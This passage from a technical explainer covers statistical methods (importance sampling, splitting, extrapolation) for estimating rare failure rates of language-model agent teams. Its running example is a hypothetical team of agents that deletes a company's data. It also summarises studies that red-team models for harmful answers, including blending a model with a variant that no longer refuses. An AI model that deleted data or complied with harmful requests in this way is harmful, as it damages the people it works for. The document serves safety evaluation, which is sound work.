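Suppose the alteration makes a typical token about 10% more or less likely. Each token then adds about 0.01 to the variance of the log-weight, if the tokens' contributions are independent:

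| Altered tokens | Variance of log-weight | Share of the sample left | Rollouts worth 1,000 unweighted ones | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (start of one plan) | 0.5 | 61% | 1,650 | $3,300 |
| 200 (one agent) | 2 | 13.5% | 7,390 | $14,800 |
| 400 (two agents) | 4 | 1.8% | 54,600 | $109,000 |
| 800 (four agents) | 8 | 0.03% | 3.0 million | $6.0 million |

Altering four agents instead of one means the test needs about 400 times as many rollouts for the same precision. With all four altered, 10,000 rollouts would have an effective sample size of only about three. 200 tokens is also short for an agent, since a long task can take many thousands.

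Only the weights of failed rollouts affect the estimated failure rate, because the others are multiplied by zero, so the evaluator should apply the formula to the failed rollouts alone. Even then, the formula somewhat overestimates the required sample, because a few enormous and very unlikely weights dominate the variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the required sample is roughly $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much the two distributions differ. For normal log-weights, $D=\sigma^2/2$. With 800 altered tokens, the required sample is then about $e^4 \approx 55$, to within a factor of about 17, whereas the variance formula gives $e^8 \approx 3{,}000$. By either measure, the required sample grows exponentially with the number of altered tokens, so doubling that number squares the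 required sample.

### Keeping the weights under control

Much of this variance comes from changes unrelated to the failure. If the altered planner formats its lists differently, the weights become noisier but deletions don't become more common. The evaluator should therefore alter the planner's behavior only where doing so makes the failure more likely.

The simplest way is to alter only one agent, which keeps 13.5% of the sample in the table instead of 0.03%. The evaluator can also alter only a few early decisions. Angell and colleagues let the altered model write the first part of a reply and the original model finish it, so every factor after the switch is 1. This works if the dangerous choice comes early. If the database team's deletions come from slips in a worker's last command, the evaluator should alter the worker at that point instead. Any rule for when to alter an agent is valid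 if it depends only on what has already happened in the rollout.

Another option is to limit the size of the alteration. If no token's log-probability changes by more than 0.05, each token adds at most 0.0025 to the variance, and 800 altered tokens still leave at least 13.5% of the sample. However, a weaker alteration produces fewer failures. Yang and colleagues found that when a fixed limit was too loose, their altered model concentrated on a few ways of producing the event and the estimates were far too low, while the event remained rare when the limit was too tight. They now monitor the effective sample size during training and adjust the limit accordingly. Capping large weights after the test is a different technique, and it biases the estimate downwards.

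The evaluator can also mix altered rollouts with ordinary ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the rollouts comes from the unmodified team, the weight for every rollout becomes

$$w(r) = \frac{\pi(r)}{\alpha\,\pi(r) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi'(r)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 10%, no weight can exceed 10. Even with a badly chosen alteration, the estimate is about as precise as plain Monte Carlo with a tenth as many rollouts. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models at each token, which gives a much weaker guarantee over a long text because a limit of 10 per token allows a weight of up to $10^{200}$ after 200 tokens.

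### Errors in the logged probabilities

The same multiplication magnifies mistakes in the token probabilities. If the logged log-ratio is too high by an average of $\varepsilon$ per token, then over $T$ altered tokens the weight is too large by a factor of $e^{T\varepsilon}$:

| Average error per token | After 200 tokens | After 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.2 times too large | 2.2 times too large |
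| 0.01 | 7.4 times too large | 3,000 times too large |

Random errors don't cancel out completely either, because the weight is an exponential. Suppose the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.03 per token. That is about half the typical shift Cooper and colleagues saw in the margin between the top two tokens when they changed the type of GPU. If the errors are independent, the average weight after 800 tokens is about 43% too high.

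Such errors can arise when one program generates the text and another computes its probabilities, or when other requests in the batch change the rounding. Batch-invariant software prevents the rounding changes. Sampling settings can also cause errors. Suppose the software around the real planner discards the least likely tokens at each step, which together hold 1% of the probability, and rescales the rest. If the log contains the real planner's probabilities from before the rescaling, each one is 1% too low. Over 200 tokens, the weight shrinks to $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, of its correct value.

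An easy check is to run the unmodified team through the whole procedure as if it were the altered one. Every weight should be exactly 1, so any other value means there is an error in the probabilities.

### Experiments on language models

Angell and colleagues began by measuring how much a single answer can hide. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open models that had been through safety training. For each request, they checked a single answer at temperature 0, then drew 10,000 answers at random:

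| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these cases may be judging errors, since even a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge's false-positive rate was much lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but the paper lists judge errors as a limitation.

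They then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request. They prepared a family of altered models, ran a pilot on a tenth of the requests to choose the model closest to the ideal proposal, and drew 1,000 answers per request from it. Most estimates agreed with the plain counts from 10,000 answers. Overall, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo. In tests on flattery and made-up facts, the advantage of importance sampling was larger for rarer behaviour.

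The comparison excluded requests for which the plain count was zero, so it provides little evidence about accuracy below 1 in 10,000. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and 10,000 plain answers can't confirm them. A 10- to 20-fold saving would reduce the database company's bill for an estimate with 30% relative error from $222,000 to between $11,000 and $22,000. However, the experiments used single replies from models that don't reason before answering, and a team's rollout is much longer.

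Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They chose events whose true probabilities they could verify, mainly the appearance of a particular token in the next 10 to 50 tokens of text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to that token even when it writes a different one. They added up these probabilities until the token first appeared and averaged the totals over ordinary runs, which gives an accurate reference value for a token that almost never appears. This let them verify rates down to 1 in $10^9$.

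The method trains a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original at each token, and then weights the copy's outputs to correct for the change. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it used on average over 800 times less computing than plain Monte Carlo, including training. With 128 samples per estimate from the trained copy, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. This is imprecise, but it is enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion.

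The method makes less sense at the database company's tolerated rate. One of the events, three particular words appearing in order, had a probability of about 1 in 10,000. To get within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time, importance sampling needed 256 samples and plain Monte Carlo about 29,000. But with the training of the copy included, the whole procedure took more than twice as much computing as plain Monte Carlo. In the single-token experiments, training took 38,400 runs per event. At $2 each, those runs would cost the company $76,800, more than the $60,000 for 29,956 plain rollouts.

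The models were also small, with about 120 million parameters in GPT-2 Small and 2.6 billion in Gemma-2, and the savings were generally smaller on Gemma-2. A single-token event also has an obvious training signal, the probability of the token. For a deletion, Yang and colleagues suggest a signal based on a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. But the database team can also lose data through a retention rule, so a signal based on delete commands would miss some failures.

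### Sampling dangerous scenarios more often

The evaluator can also leave the agents unchanged and change how often each scenario appears. The token probabilities then cancel, and the weight is the scenario's share of real work divided by its share of the test. This works with closed services, and the weights don't collapse as rollouts get longer. Neyman allocation between the three types of request is a simple case, and finer distinctions between scenarios can save more.

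Suppose requests with two nearly identical database names make up 0.06% of the company's work and fail 15% of the time, while all other requests fail once in 100,000 rollouts. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) proves that the best test makes each scenario's share proportional to its real share times the square root of its failure probability. The best rule for groups of requests is nearly the same, so the requests with similar names should make up about 7% of the test. Estimating the overall rate with a relative error of 30% then takes about 12,800 rollouts (about $26,000) instead of 111,000 ($222,000).

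Over 90% of the remaining variance comes from the ordinary requests, where failures are still rare. The estimate also depends on the 0.06% share being accurate. If the real share is twice as high, the true failure rate is almost twice the estimate. A log of 2,000 requests would contain only one or two such cases, too few to measure the share accurately.

The evaluator also has to find out which scenarios are dangerous, although the failures that would reveal them are rare. Uesato and colleagues did this by studying the failures of weaker agents. They tested simulated cars and a simulated human figure that had to stay standing, and one version of the figure fell only once in 110,000 runs. Earlier versions from the same training had fallen much more often, so the researchers trained a program on those falls to predict which starting positions were dangerous. They then needed 750 runs instead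 of 11,000 for the cars (a 14-fold reduction) and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the figure (34-fold) to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time.

The database company could similarly learn from the failures of an older or cheaper model. This works only if that model and the current one fail on similar requests. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain Monte Carlo and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

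Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to language models in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They turned school mathematics problems into templates, each with about 100,000 variants that differ in their names and numbers. Failures often clustered on a few values. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method runs a batch of problems, shifts the sampling towards values that appeared in failures, and repeats this up to ten times. They mixed 10% to 50% of the original distribution back in to limit the size of the importance weights.

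The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, but most savings were below fivefold and a few settings showed none. The 156-fold saving depended on taking a majority vote of 16 answers to each problem; with four answers, the saving on the same template was only 6%. Voting removes random errors and leaves the errors a model makes consistently on particular problems. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well without voting, when failures are more scattered. The database team carries out each request once, so its failures may well be scattered too.

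### Failures that the proposal misses

The most dangerous error in importance sampling is an underestimate that looks precise because the altered rollouts miss one kind of failure. Suppose direct commands and retention rules each cause 0.5 of the database team's deletions per 10,000 rollouts, so the true rate is 1 in 10,000. An alteration makes direct deletions 1,000 times as common but retention-rule deletions one-tenth as common. In 2,000 altered rollouts, the company should expect about 100 direct deletions, each with a weight of 0.001, and almost certainly no retention-rule deletions. The estimate is then 0.5 in 10,000, half the true rate, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.6.

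In about 99% of such tests, no retention-rule deletion appears, and the estimate is half the true rate. In the other 1%, one appears with a weight of 10 and adds 50 in 10,000 to the estimate, which makes it about 50 times the true rate. The estimate is right on average over many tests.

The effective sample size doesn't reveal whether the sample has missed some ways of failing. In the usual case, all 100 failures have the same weight, so they count as 100 full observations. Yang and colleagues point out that the observed weights can look excellent even when unseen ways of failing make the true variance arbitrarily large.

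The estimated standard error is no more reliable. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which each sample is 100 flips of a fair coin, weighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The weights should average 1, but a typical one is about 0.00016. The average over a small number of samples is therefore usually much too low, and its estimated standard error is misleadingly small. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that the estimated variance will probably fall below any chosen tolerance by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, not on how hard the problem is.

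Reichherzer and colleagues observed this kind of failure in models that write code. They compared two versions of importance sampling with direct counts on 12 targets where a program can be insecure in several ways. For one target with a true rate of 1.2 in 10,000, none of the insecure programs from the direct count appeared among the altered model's failures. The two importance sampling estimates were 1.3% and 1.6% of the direct count, and neither 95% interval extended above 3% of it. On another target with no overlap, a single rare failure made one estimate 11 times the direct count. When the altered model's failures included at least 90% of those in the direct count, every estimate was within a factor of 1.6 of the direct count. An evaluator can't compute this overlap in advance, because it requires the direct count that importance sampling is meant to replace. Reichherzer and colleagues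 therefore rely mainly on extrapolation and use importance sampling as a cross-check.

Some checks help, though none is conclusive. The weights of all rollouts, failed or not, should average about 1. Checking this can expose errors in the logged probabilities, but the missing retention-rule deletions would change the average by only 0.00005. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest sampling until the largest weight is below some share of the total, such as 1%. They also give a counterexample in which half of the real probability lies on one outcome that the proposal rarely produces, and all the other outcomes have equal weights. If the rare outcome isn't sampled, the check passes even though the estimate is half of what it should be.

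A more informative check uses failures the company already knows about. If the red team has a log of a retention-rule deletion, the evaluator can compute its weight from the two models' token probabilities without new rollouts. A weight of 10, when the other failures have weights of 0.001, shows that the alteration samples this route to failure too rarely. The company can also repeat the estimate with a different alteration. If the two estimates differ, at least one is wrong, but they can agree and still both miss the same kind of failure. It can also test the method on the red team's request with two similar database names, where 15% of rollouts fail and plain counting needs few rollouts.

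Ordinary rollouts are the only protection against a way of failing that nobody has thought of. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes tests that reserve some runs for normal operating conditions, and stresses that the resulting upper bound depends on assumptions, such as the simulator being realistic. If a share $\alpha$ of the rollouts comes from the unmodified team, the failure rate across all rollouts is at least $\alpha$ times the real team's rate. A test of $n$ rollouts with no failures therefore bounds the real rate at about $3/(\alpha n)$, even if the modified team misses some kinds of failure. With $\alpha$ at 10%, a bound of 1 in 10,000 would take about 300,000 rollouts without a failure, ten times as many as plain Monte Carlo.

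## Splitting: restarting from runs that come close to failure

Splitting makes failures more common in a test without altering the agents. The evaluator runs the real team, saves the state of any rollout that has moved towards failure, and continues several copies from that point with fresh randomness. It doesn't require token probabilities, so it can work with closed models. But the evaluator must be able to save and restore the whole team mid-rollout, and to tell which rollouts are getting closer to failure.

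### Turning one rare event into several common ones

Suppose the database team deletes data only after four steps in order: the planner proposes a destructive step, a worker accepts it, the reviewer passes it, and the command executes. Let $A_k$ be the event that a rollout gets through step $k$. A rollout can't reach a step without passing the earlier ones, so if each step has a probability of 0.1 given the one before,

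$$p = \Pr(A_1)\,\Pr(A_2 \mid A_1)\,\Pr(A_3 \mid A_2)\,\Pr(A_4 \mid A_3) = 0.1^4 = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

The evaluator starts 1,000 rollouts. The planner proposes a destructive step in about 100 of them, and the evaluator saves the state of each at that moment. The evaluator then runs 1,000 continuations from randomly chosen saved states, each lasting until a worker accepts the step or the rollout ends. After doing the same for the remaining two stages, they multiply the four fractions of runs that reached each stage.

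If all the partial rollouts were independent, the squared relative error with $M$ of them per stage would be roughly the sum of the stages' squared relative errors, a standard approximation that López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, apply to failures of wireless networks:

$$r^2 \approx \sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{1-p_k}{p_k M} = 4\times\frac{0.9}{0.1\times 1{,}000} = 0.036, \qquad r \approx 19\%.$$

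Plain Monte Carlo would need about 278,000 rollouts for the same precision, which would cost $556,000. The 4,000 partial rollouts would cost at most $8,000, since none is longer than a full rollout. Within a reasonable range, the number of stages has little effect on the error. With 4,000 partial rollouts in total, six equal stages would give an error of 18%, but two stages with a probability of 1 in 100 each would give 31%.

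The fractions have to come from states that the team actually reached. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study tests that start an agent from a prepared state at each milestone of a task. Such a test can't check whether the prepared states resemble those agents reach in use. And as with separately tested agents, the evaluator can't safely multiply the rates if the steps share a cause. Suppose 10% of requests contain a misleading instruction that makes all four steps toward a deletion happen, and none of the steps happen on other requests. Testing each step on fresh requests would give a rate of 10%, and multiplying the four rates would give 1 in 10,000, but the real deletion rate would be 1 in 10. Splitting gets this case right because each copy keeps its original request. After the first stage, every copy contains the misleading instruction, so the remaining three fractions are 100%.

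### Four versions of the method

The example above is *fixed-level splitting*, in which the evaluator sets the stages in advance. Its estimate is right on average if the number of attempts per stage is also fixed. If the evaluator runs each stage until it reaches a target number of successes, the measured fraction of successes is slightly too high on average, because the stage always ends on a success. The evaluator can also give every successful rollout the same number of copies. With stage probabilities of 0.1, ten copies keep the population steady, five halve it at every stage, and twenty double it. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) cites a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and colleagues that favours a steady population.

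*Adaptive multilevel splitting* chooses the levels during the test. It needs a *progress score*, a number indicating how close a partial rollout is to failure. Each round removes the $K$ lowest-scoring of $N$ runs and replaces each with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, restarted from the moment that survivor first passed the removed runs' scores. The final estimate is the share of runs that fail, multiplied by $(N-K)/N$ once for each round. With 1,000 rollouts and 100 replacements per round, reaching a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 87 rounds. Gozzo (2025), in *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, uses the method to price financial options that rarely pay out, with savings of up to 200-fold. Survivors have to be chosen at random, since Gozzo warns that any fixed rule for removing or copying runs introduces bias.

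*Subset simulation* also chooses its levels during the test, usually by keeping the top 10% of cases. It produces new cases by making small random changes to the ones it kept, and rejects any change that takes a case below the current level. These changes can be made to the input, so the method suits deterministic systems, where a copy with a fresh seed would only repeat the original.

*Weighted ensemble* gives each rollout a weight and lets the evaluator copy promising rollouts without discarding all the others. Liu and colleagues apply it to partial texts. For the database team it would work like this:

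1. Start 100 rollouts, each with a weight of 0.01.
2. Run the unmodified team until a checkpoint, such as the end of planning. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the partial rollouts into groups by progress score, and add up the weights in each group.
4. Decide how many copies each group should have. Within a group, draw that many parents at random with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
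5. Continue the copies with fresh randomness to the next checkpoint, and repeat. At the end, add up the weights of the rollouts that failed.

Suppose 5 of the 100 plans contain a destructive step and 95 don't, and the evaluator wants 50 copies in each group. Each risky copy then has a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001, and each harmless one has 0.95/50 = 0.019. A risky parent has 10 copies on average, with a total weight of 0.01, the same as before. In general, a parent of weight $w_i$ in a group with total weight $W$ and $n$ copies keeps an expected weight of

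$$n \times \frac{w_i}{W} \times \frac{W}{n} = w_i .$$

This is why the estimate is unbiased. Let $V_i$ be the probability that partial rollout $i$ will end in failure, given everything that has happened in it so far. At the start, the sum $\sum_i w_i V_i$ has the expected value $p$. Running the agents doesn't change this expected value, because a rollout's current failure probability is the average of the ones it could have at the next checkpoint. Copying doesn't change it either, because each parent's expected weight stays the same. At the end, every $V_i$ is 0 or 1, and the sum is the total weight of the failed rollouts. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds for any way of forming the groups. Bad groups make the estimate noisier but not wrong on average. (Importance weights, by contrast, correct for changes to the system.)

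| Version | What the evaluator copies | Right on average? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-level splitting | Rollouts that pass a stage set in advance | Yes, with a fixed number of attempts per stage |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | Random survivors, after removing the lowest scores | Yes, with random choices and correct handling of ties |
| Subset simulation | Cases above a moving threshold, with small changes | Only approximately; the bias shrinks as the sample grows |
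| Weighted ensemble | Rollouts within each group, with weights | Yes, for any groups |

All of the "yes" entries assume that a restored copy behaves exactly as the original rollout could have.

### Saving and restoring a whole team

A snapshot of the database team must contain the text that each of the four agents has read and written, their files and running programs, the test database and its backups, the clock, and any unread messages or unanswered tool calls. If it leaves out a query that a worker is still waiting for, the restarted run may hang or repeat the query, which the original run would not have done.

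*Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering interrupted agent training runs, saves an agent's context together with its container, the isolated environment where its commands run. It takes snapshots only when no command is running, and restores each snapshot in a fresh container. With four agents, there may be few moments when no command is running. The evaluator can hold back new commands until the current ones finish, but this pause may prevent timeouts that would have led to a failure.

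Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from the middle of its earlier attempts at software repairs. They re-executed the recorded commands in a fresh container, checked the output and file changes against the record after every step, and then let the agent continue with a new seed. They reconstructed 70 of 94 attempts this way and left out the others, whose commands printed values that changed from run to run. An evaluator who wants a failure rate can't leave out such rollouts, because the changing data and timeouts that make a rollout hard to reconstruct may also make it more likely to fail. Saving the live state avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on deterministic replay.

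Each copy also needs new random numbers, so it must not reuse a saved random number generator or stored model replies. To check for such errors, Shen and colleagues also restarted the agent from the beginning of a task and compared its success rate with that of ordinary runs. The company should make the same comparison using the rate of deletions made at the red team's request, which happen often enough to compare.

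External services are harder to restore, because nobody can unsend an email or rewind a cloud provider's account. If 50 copies of a rollout share one cloud account, each will see the others' changes. The company could give every copy its own account, take snapshots only before the first external call, or replace the service with a copyable simulator, as long as the simulator produces realistic timeouts and errors.

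### Choosing a progress score

The best possible score is $V$, the probability that the current rollout will end in failure. Yang and colleagues point out that using $V$ is circular, because its value at the start of a rollout is the rate the evaluator wants to know. Training a model to predict $V$ doesn't avoid the problem, since ordinary rollouts of the database team provide only one failure in 10,000 to learn from. A yes-or-no event such as a deletion also has no natural in-between values, unlike a water level or a queue length.

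In practice, the evaluator has to build a score from knowledge of the system. López and Azarbahram recommend a score that rises on average as failure approaches, gives early warning, and has a clear operational meaning. For the database team, the score could count how many of the four steps have happened and add points if the backups are out of date or the agent has permission to delete.

A score based on steps works poorly when one step is much rarer than the others. Suppose the first three steps each happen half the time, because the team often handles legitimate deletions, and the last happens 1 time in 1,250. The failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, but with 1,000 partial rollouts per stage the relative error is 112% instead of 19%, and 45% of tests would estimate a rate of zero. Plain Monte Carlo with 4,000 full rollouts would have an error of 158%, so splitting would hardly help. The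 evaluator would have to find an earlier sign that distinguishes the dangerous cases within the last stage.

The score may also stay low on some routes to failure. If half of all deletions come from retention rules that no agent describes as destructive, those rollouts never pass the first stage, and fixed-level splitting gives an estimate of half the true rate. Adaptive multilevel splitting has the same weakness, because it is unbiased only if every failing rollout reaches the top score. Weighted ensemble keeps some rollouts in the low-scoring group, so it can still find these deletions, but they will be rare and carry large weights, as in importance sampling with a bad proposal.

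A language model may be a poor judge of how close a rollout is to disaster. Shen and colleagues had four models mark the first mistake in 47 failed repair attempts. They then measured the agent's chance of success just before and just after each marked step by restarting it at least 16 times from each point. At 64 of the 95 steps tested, the chance of success did not fall at all. Sixteen restarts can miss a small change, and these were ordinary coding failures, but the result is good reason to test a model's scores before using them. On a scenario where failures are common, the company can continue partial rollouts with low, middle and high scores and check whether the high-scoring ones fail more often.

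The accuracy of splitting depends heavily on the quality of the score. For adaptive multilevel splitting with one replacement per round, Gozzo gives theoretical limits on the variance in large populations. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a population of 1,000 rollouts, these limits imply a relative error of about 10% at best and 450% at worst. A thousand plain rollouts would have a relative error of 316%, so splitting with a bad score can be less accurate than not splitting.

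### Shared ancestors and the error bar

The 19% in the first example assumes that the partial rollouts are independent, but rollouts copied from the same saved state share a history. After the first stage, all 1,000 continuations come from about 100 saved states, and by the last stage many of them may have the same few ancestors. If one of those ancestors contained an unusually dangerous plan, its descendants will raise the estimate together.

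Splitting is also limited by the number of scenarios its starting rollouts cover. In the earlier example, requests with nearly identical database names make up 0.06% of the work and cause most of the deletions. A set of 1,000 starting rollouts has a 55% chance of including no such request. If so, splitting would estimate the failure rate of the other requests, about 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of the true rate. The company can fix this by starting more rollouts on the dangerous requests and correcting for their real share of the work, as in the previous section.

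To get an error bar, the evaluator should repeat the whole procedure several times, with new scenarios and new randomness from the beginning, and measure how much the final estimates vary. The repetitions share no ancestors, so they are independent. With $R$ repetitions and a standard deviation of $s$ between their estimates, the standard error of their average is $s/\sqrt{R}$. Replacing one large run with several smaller repetitions loses very little precision. In the ideal four-stage example, ten repetitions with 100 partial rollouts per stage use the same 4,000 partial rollouts as one large run, and their average has a relative error of about 20% instead of 19%.

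The ten repetitions can agree closely and still be inaccurate, since all of them may lack a request with similar names. The estimates also tend to be skewed, with many low values and a few very high ones, so an interval based on a few repetitions can be too narrow.

### Results on language models

The most direct comparison with plain Monte Carlo found only a modest reduction in the number of samples needed. Liu and colleagues applied weighted ensemble to TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, and estimated how often its continuation of one prompt would get a high score from a toxicity classifier. Their reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000 came from about a million plain Monte Carlo samples. The best version of weighted ensemble needed about half as many samples as plain Monte Carlo. It grouped partial stories by the model's internal representations at first and by the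 classifier's score later, so it requires access to the model's internals, which a closed service doesn't provide. Grouping by the classifier's score alone took 2.6 times as many samples as plain Monte Carlo, and random grouping took more than five times as many.

The average estimate over 40 runs was within 4% of the reference rate. This agreement is partly luck, since the reference rate is based on about 13 events and has a standard error of 28%. Estimates from single runs of 14,336 stories had a standard deviation larger than the rate itself.

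Liu and colleagues also tested the method on harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, with reference rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. At the two higher rates, the estimates from 1,024 samples had standard deviations of 0.52 and 0.76 percentage points over five runs. The binomial formula gives 0.50 and 0.60 for plain Monte Carlo with the same number of samples, so there was no gain. At 0.25%, the estimate varied less than it would have with plain Monte Carlo, but five runs are too few to say by how much.

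A clearer advantage of weighted ensemble is that the evaluator can change the definition of failure after the runs have finished. Liu and colleagues did this on another story prompt, using a broader definition that raised the reference rate from 4 to 29 in 100,000. Estimates from the existing weighted samples differed from the new reference rate by 1% to 14%. Estimates from two methods whose sampling had targeted the narrower definition were about 60% too low.

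Splitting can do better when the behaviour has a natural score. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, which applies subset simulation to prompts. It turns a list of random numbers into a short prompt, so that small changes to the numbers can produce new prompts, and it scores answers by their length or repetitiveness. The researchers tested 10 open models on both length and repetitiveness, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, they estimated that 2.3 in 10,000 prompts led to an answer of at least 6,000 tokens. This took 3,700 evaluations, in which plain sampling would have produced fewer than one such answer on average.

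They compared the method with plain Monte Carlo in four set-ups, with five independent runs each, and every average fell within the plain estimate's 95% interval. They make no claim about accuracy at rates lower than those they checked, and warn that ties between scores can bias the estimate. The rates also depend on artificial prompts. Generating the prompts with a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, so the results are useful for comparing models but don't predict how often users will see such answers.

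*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-made score with one computed from a neural network's internal representations. It was first tested on errors in recognising handwritten digits, where the true rate averaged 4 in 1,000. SCARCE's estimate was very close to this, while conventional subset simulation with a badly set threshold gave 2.4 times the true rate.

For safety violations by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues report an average error of 2.6%, but the reference rates used to measure that error were uncertain by about 28%. The violations were also fairly common in the data, occurring in 5% to 25% of attack conversations. The study obtained rates around 1 in 10,000 by assuming that attackers make up as little as 1 in 1,000 users. The method also needs a correction factor fitted to labelled examples. On a different kind of attack, the old factor gave an error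 of 42%, and refitting it reduced the error to 2.9%. A company that has never seen its agents delete data has no real failures to use for this fitting.

With 95% confidence, SCARCE's estimate is at most 20 times the probability being estimated, even if the evaluator stops early. This guarantee limits only overestimates, but the database company needs protection against an estimate that is too low.

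Two other studies estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, but on very small models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used adaptive multilevel splitting to estimate how often a model with one, two or four layers would choose a particular next token on random inputs. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The reference values came from 4.3 billion samples, in which the rarest events each occurred only about four times. The progress score was the gap between the target token and the model's top choice, which is far more informative than any signal available for a deletion.

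The method varies the model's internal activations instead of its inputs. It is therefore unbiased only if a fitted distribution matches the real activations and the random changes explore that distribution thoroughly. Some of the activations may not correspond to any possible input. Unlike importance sampling on the inputs, the method rarely returned an estimate of zero, and it was less biased than an older method based on activations. The older method tends to overestimate, and it scored better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates more heavily, which may well be the right penalty for a safety decision. They compare these estimators with one another and don't report a saving over plain Monte Carlo.

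*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to TinyStories-8M. A Markov chain cuts a story at some point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme scores. The analysis then corrects for this bias. Using about 400 million tokens for each method, Dorman and colleagues compared the chain with plain sampling. The chain estimated the frequency of unusually hard-to-read stories far beyond the range that 4 million plain samples could reach. They computed error bars by resampling whole independent chains, for the same reason that splitting needs whole repetitions. They had no reference values for the rarest stories, and some of those estimates changed by nearly their full size when the chains ran twice as long. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known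 probabilities, it found none of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

None of these five studies tested interacting agents, or even a single agent that uses tools. Shen and colleagues did save and resume a real coding agent, but they measured common failures of one agent at a time. Before relying on splitting, the company should try it on the red team's request, where 200 plain rollouts measure the failure rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to expose a serious error in the snapshots or the score.

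## Extrapolating from conditions where failures are common

The evaluator measures the failure rate under conditions where failures are common, fits a trend, and extrapolates to conditions where failures are too rare to count. They therefore don't have to sample the rare failures.

Suppose the company can blend its planner with a less careful model at a strength $s$, where 0 is the real planner and 1 is the careless one. It runs 1,000 rollouts at each of three strengths and sees 400 deletions at strength 1, 80 at 0.8 and 16 at 0.6. Each step of 0.2 divides the rate by five, so the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line:

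$$\ln p(s) \approx a + b\,s .$$

Three more steps bring the strength to 0 and divide the rate by 125, so the estimated rate is 1.6%/125, or 1.3 in 10,000. The test costs $6,000. The 95% interval from sampling error is about 0.6 to 2.9 in 10,000. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 44,000 rollouts ($88,000) to match that precision.

But the interval is valid only if the line stays straight all the way down. If the rate falls by a factor of three instead of five at each of the last three steps, the true rate is 5.9 in 10,000, twice the upper end of the interval. More rollouts at the same three strengths would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Importance sampling and unbiased forms of splitting give estimates that are right on average without this assumption.

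Engineers have long used the same idea in accelerated testing, where they run components at high temperature or voltage to predict how long the components will last in normal use. Escobar and Meeker (2006) write in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* that engineers typically justify the extrapolation, "correctly or incorrectly", by a physical model or by experience with similar units. Evaluators of language-model agent teams have no physical law and little experience to rely on, so they have to test the trend itself.

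### Between a safer and a less safe model

Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which the software then converts into a probability. If $\ell_0$ stands for the logits of the real model and $\ell_1$ for those of a less safe variant, the blend at strength $s$ is

$$\ell_s = (1-s)\,\ell_0 + s\,\ell_1 .$$

The software computes both sets of logits after every new token, so each choice depends on both models. Reichherzer and colleagues credit Pernice and Aranguri with using this path for extrapolation, which the pair tested in 2026 on Qwen 3 4B and a version of it that no longer refuses harmful requests. The search starts near the real model, with 10 rollouts at each strength, and raises the strength until at least half of them comply with the request. It then works back towards the real model with up to 100 rollouts per strength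 until none comply. Where the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm was roughly linear in $s$, and a line through those points, extended to $s=0$, gives the estimate there.

The reported saving of up to 30-fold applies to ranking requests by risk. The test used harmful requests that the model had never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to predict which of them would succeed at least once in 100,000. Accuracy was the chance that a request that succeeded had a higher estimate than one that didn't, so a method could get a perfect score even if every estimate were ten times too high. The ranking would help the company decide which requests to examine first, but it wouldn't show whether the team meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

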